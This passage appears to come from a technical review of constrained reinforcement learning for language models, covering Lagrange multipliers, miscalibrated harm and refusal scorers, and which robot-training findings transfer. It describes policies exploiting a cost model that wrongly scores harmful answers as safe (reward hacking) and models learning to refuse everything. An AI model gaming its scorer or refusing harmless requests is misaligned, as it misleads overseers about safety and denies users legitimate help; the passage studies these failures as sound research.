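| Correct answers, 3 billion parameters | 0.642 | 0.751 | 0.802 |
| Correct answers, 7 billion parameters | 0.891 | 0.731 | 0.887 |

Standardising the reward and cost terms separately beat combining them first on every measure, though barely on collisions. The case against PPO's critic is weaker, because PPO-Lagrangian caused fewer collisions and matched GRPO's accuracy with the largest model. None of the three methods met the target of staying on the drivable area in 99 per cent of real scenes; the best reached 93 per cent.

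### When the cost score is wrong

The multiplier is adjusted according to the difference between the average score and the limit, so training can enforce the wrong limit even if the scorer ranks answers well. Han shows that if the average score is too high by b and the multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate is held at the limit minus b. If a scorer understated harm by 5 percentage points, a limit of 10 per cent would in effect become 15 per cent, and the training curves would still show the constraint as satisfied.

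Han trained a two-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, with limits of 10 per cent on harmful answers and 10 per cent on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer, another open model, overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6 per cent. The multiplier for that limit kept rising even though the model refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests, and the resulting pressure against refusing undermined the limit on harmful answers.

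The remedy is to fit a correction on a few hundred labelled answers, which preserves the scorer's ranking but brings its average close to the true rate. The table shows results on new prompts over three seeds. Both constrained versions standardise reward and cost separately.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Final λ on harm | Final λ on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | none | none |
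| Limits on raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Limits on corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Correcting the scores reduced harm much more than adding the limits did. The refusal figures come from only 100 requests. On a larger set of 400, the corrected version refused at most 2 per cent. Even with corrected scores, the limit applies only to the training prompts, so harm on new prompts can exceed it. In another set of runs, limits of 20, 10 and 5 per cent gave harm rates of 12.0, 7.6 and 6.5 per cent on new prompts.

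Correcting the average can't stop the policy from finding particular answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. SAC's actor exploits a cost critic that underestimates cost in the same way, but the robot eventually tries the action and the environment returns its true cost. A cost model is normally frozen during PPO training, so the error persists until people label new answers. The KL penalty helps indirectly by keeping the policy's answers close to the kind of text the cost model was trained on.

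Repeating the labelling, as Safe RLHF does, is the more direct remedy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining the reward model between rounds reduced over-optimisation, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists across training methods and model sizes.

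### Which robot findings carry over

The multiplier behaves much the same way in language-model training. An adaptive weight outperforms a fixed one, momentum makes the adaptive weight lag, and the way an algorithm normalises reward and cost can change what λ means. PPO's clip also has the same weakness. Çağatan and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch about eight times and usually collapsed at 16. The quadratic penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization* kept training stable for longer, with similar accuracy.

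Language models can learn to refuse everything, much as robots can learn to stand still. Han's limit on refusals is meant to prevent this, just as the *CaT* constraint on following the commanded speed is meant to keep robots moving.

Harm during training is mostly not a concern for language models, because a harmful answer written in training normally reaches only scoring models and annotators. SAC's advantage of needing fewer dangerous steps therefore matters less here, unless the model can act on real systems while it learns. SAC's usual actor update also doesn't work on discrete tokens.

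A limit on average cost also no longer bounds the worst episodes, because that bound requires costs that are never negative, and a cost model can give negative scores. A robot benchmark can show that a policy met its limit by counting unsafe steps. For a language model, an average score within the limit is evidence of safety only to the extent that fresh human labels agree with the cost model on the trained policy's answers.
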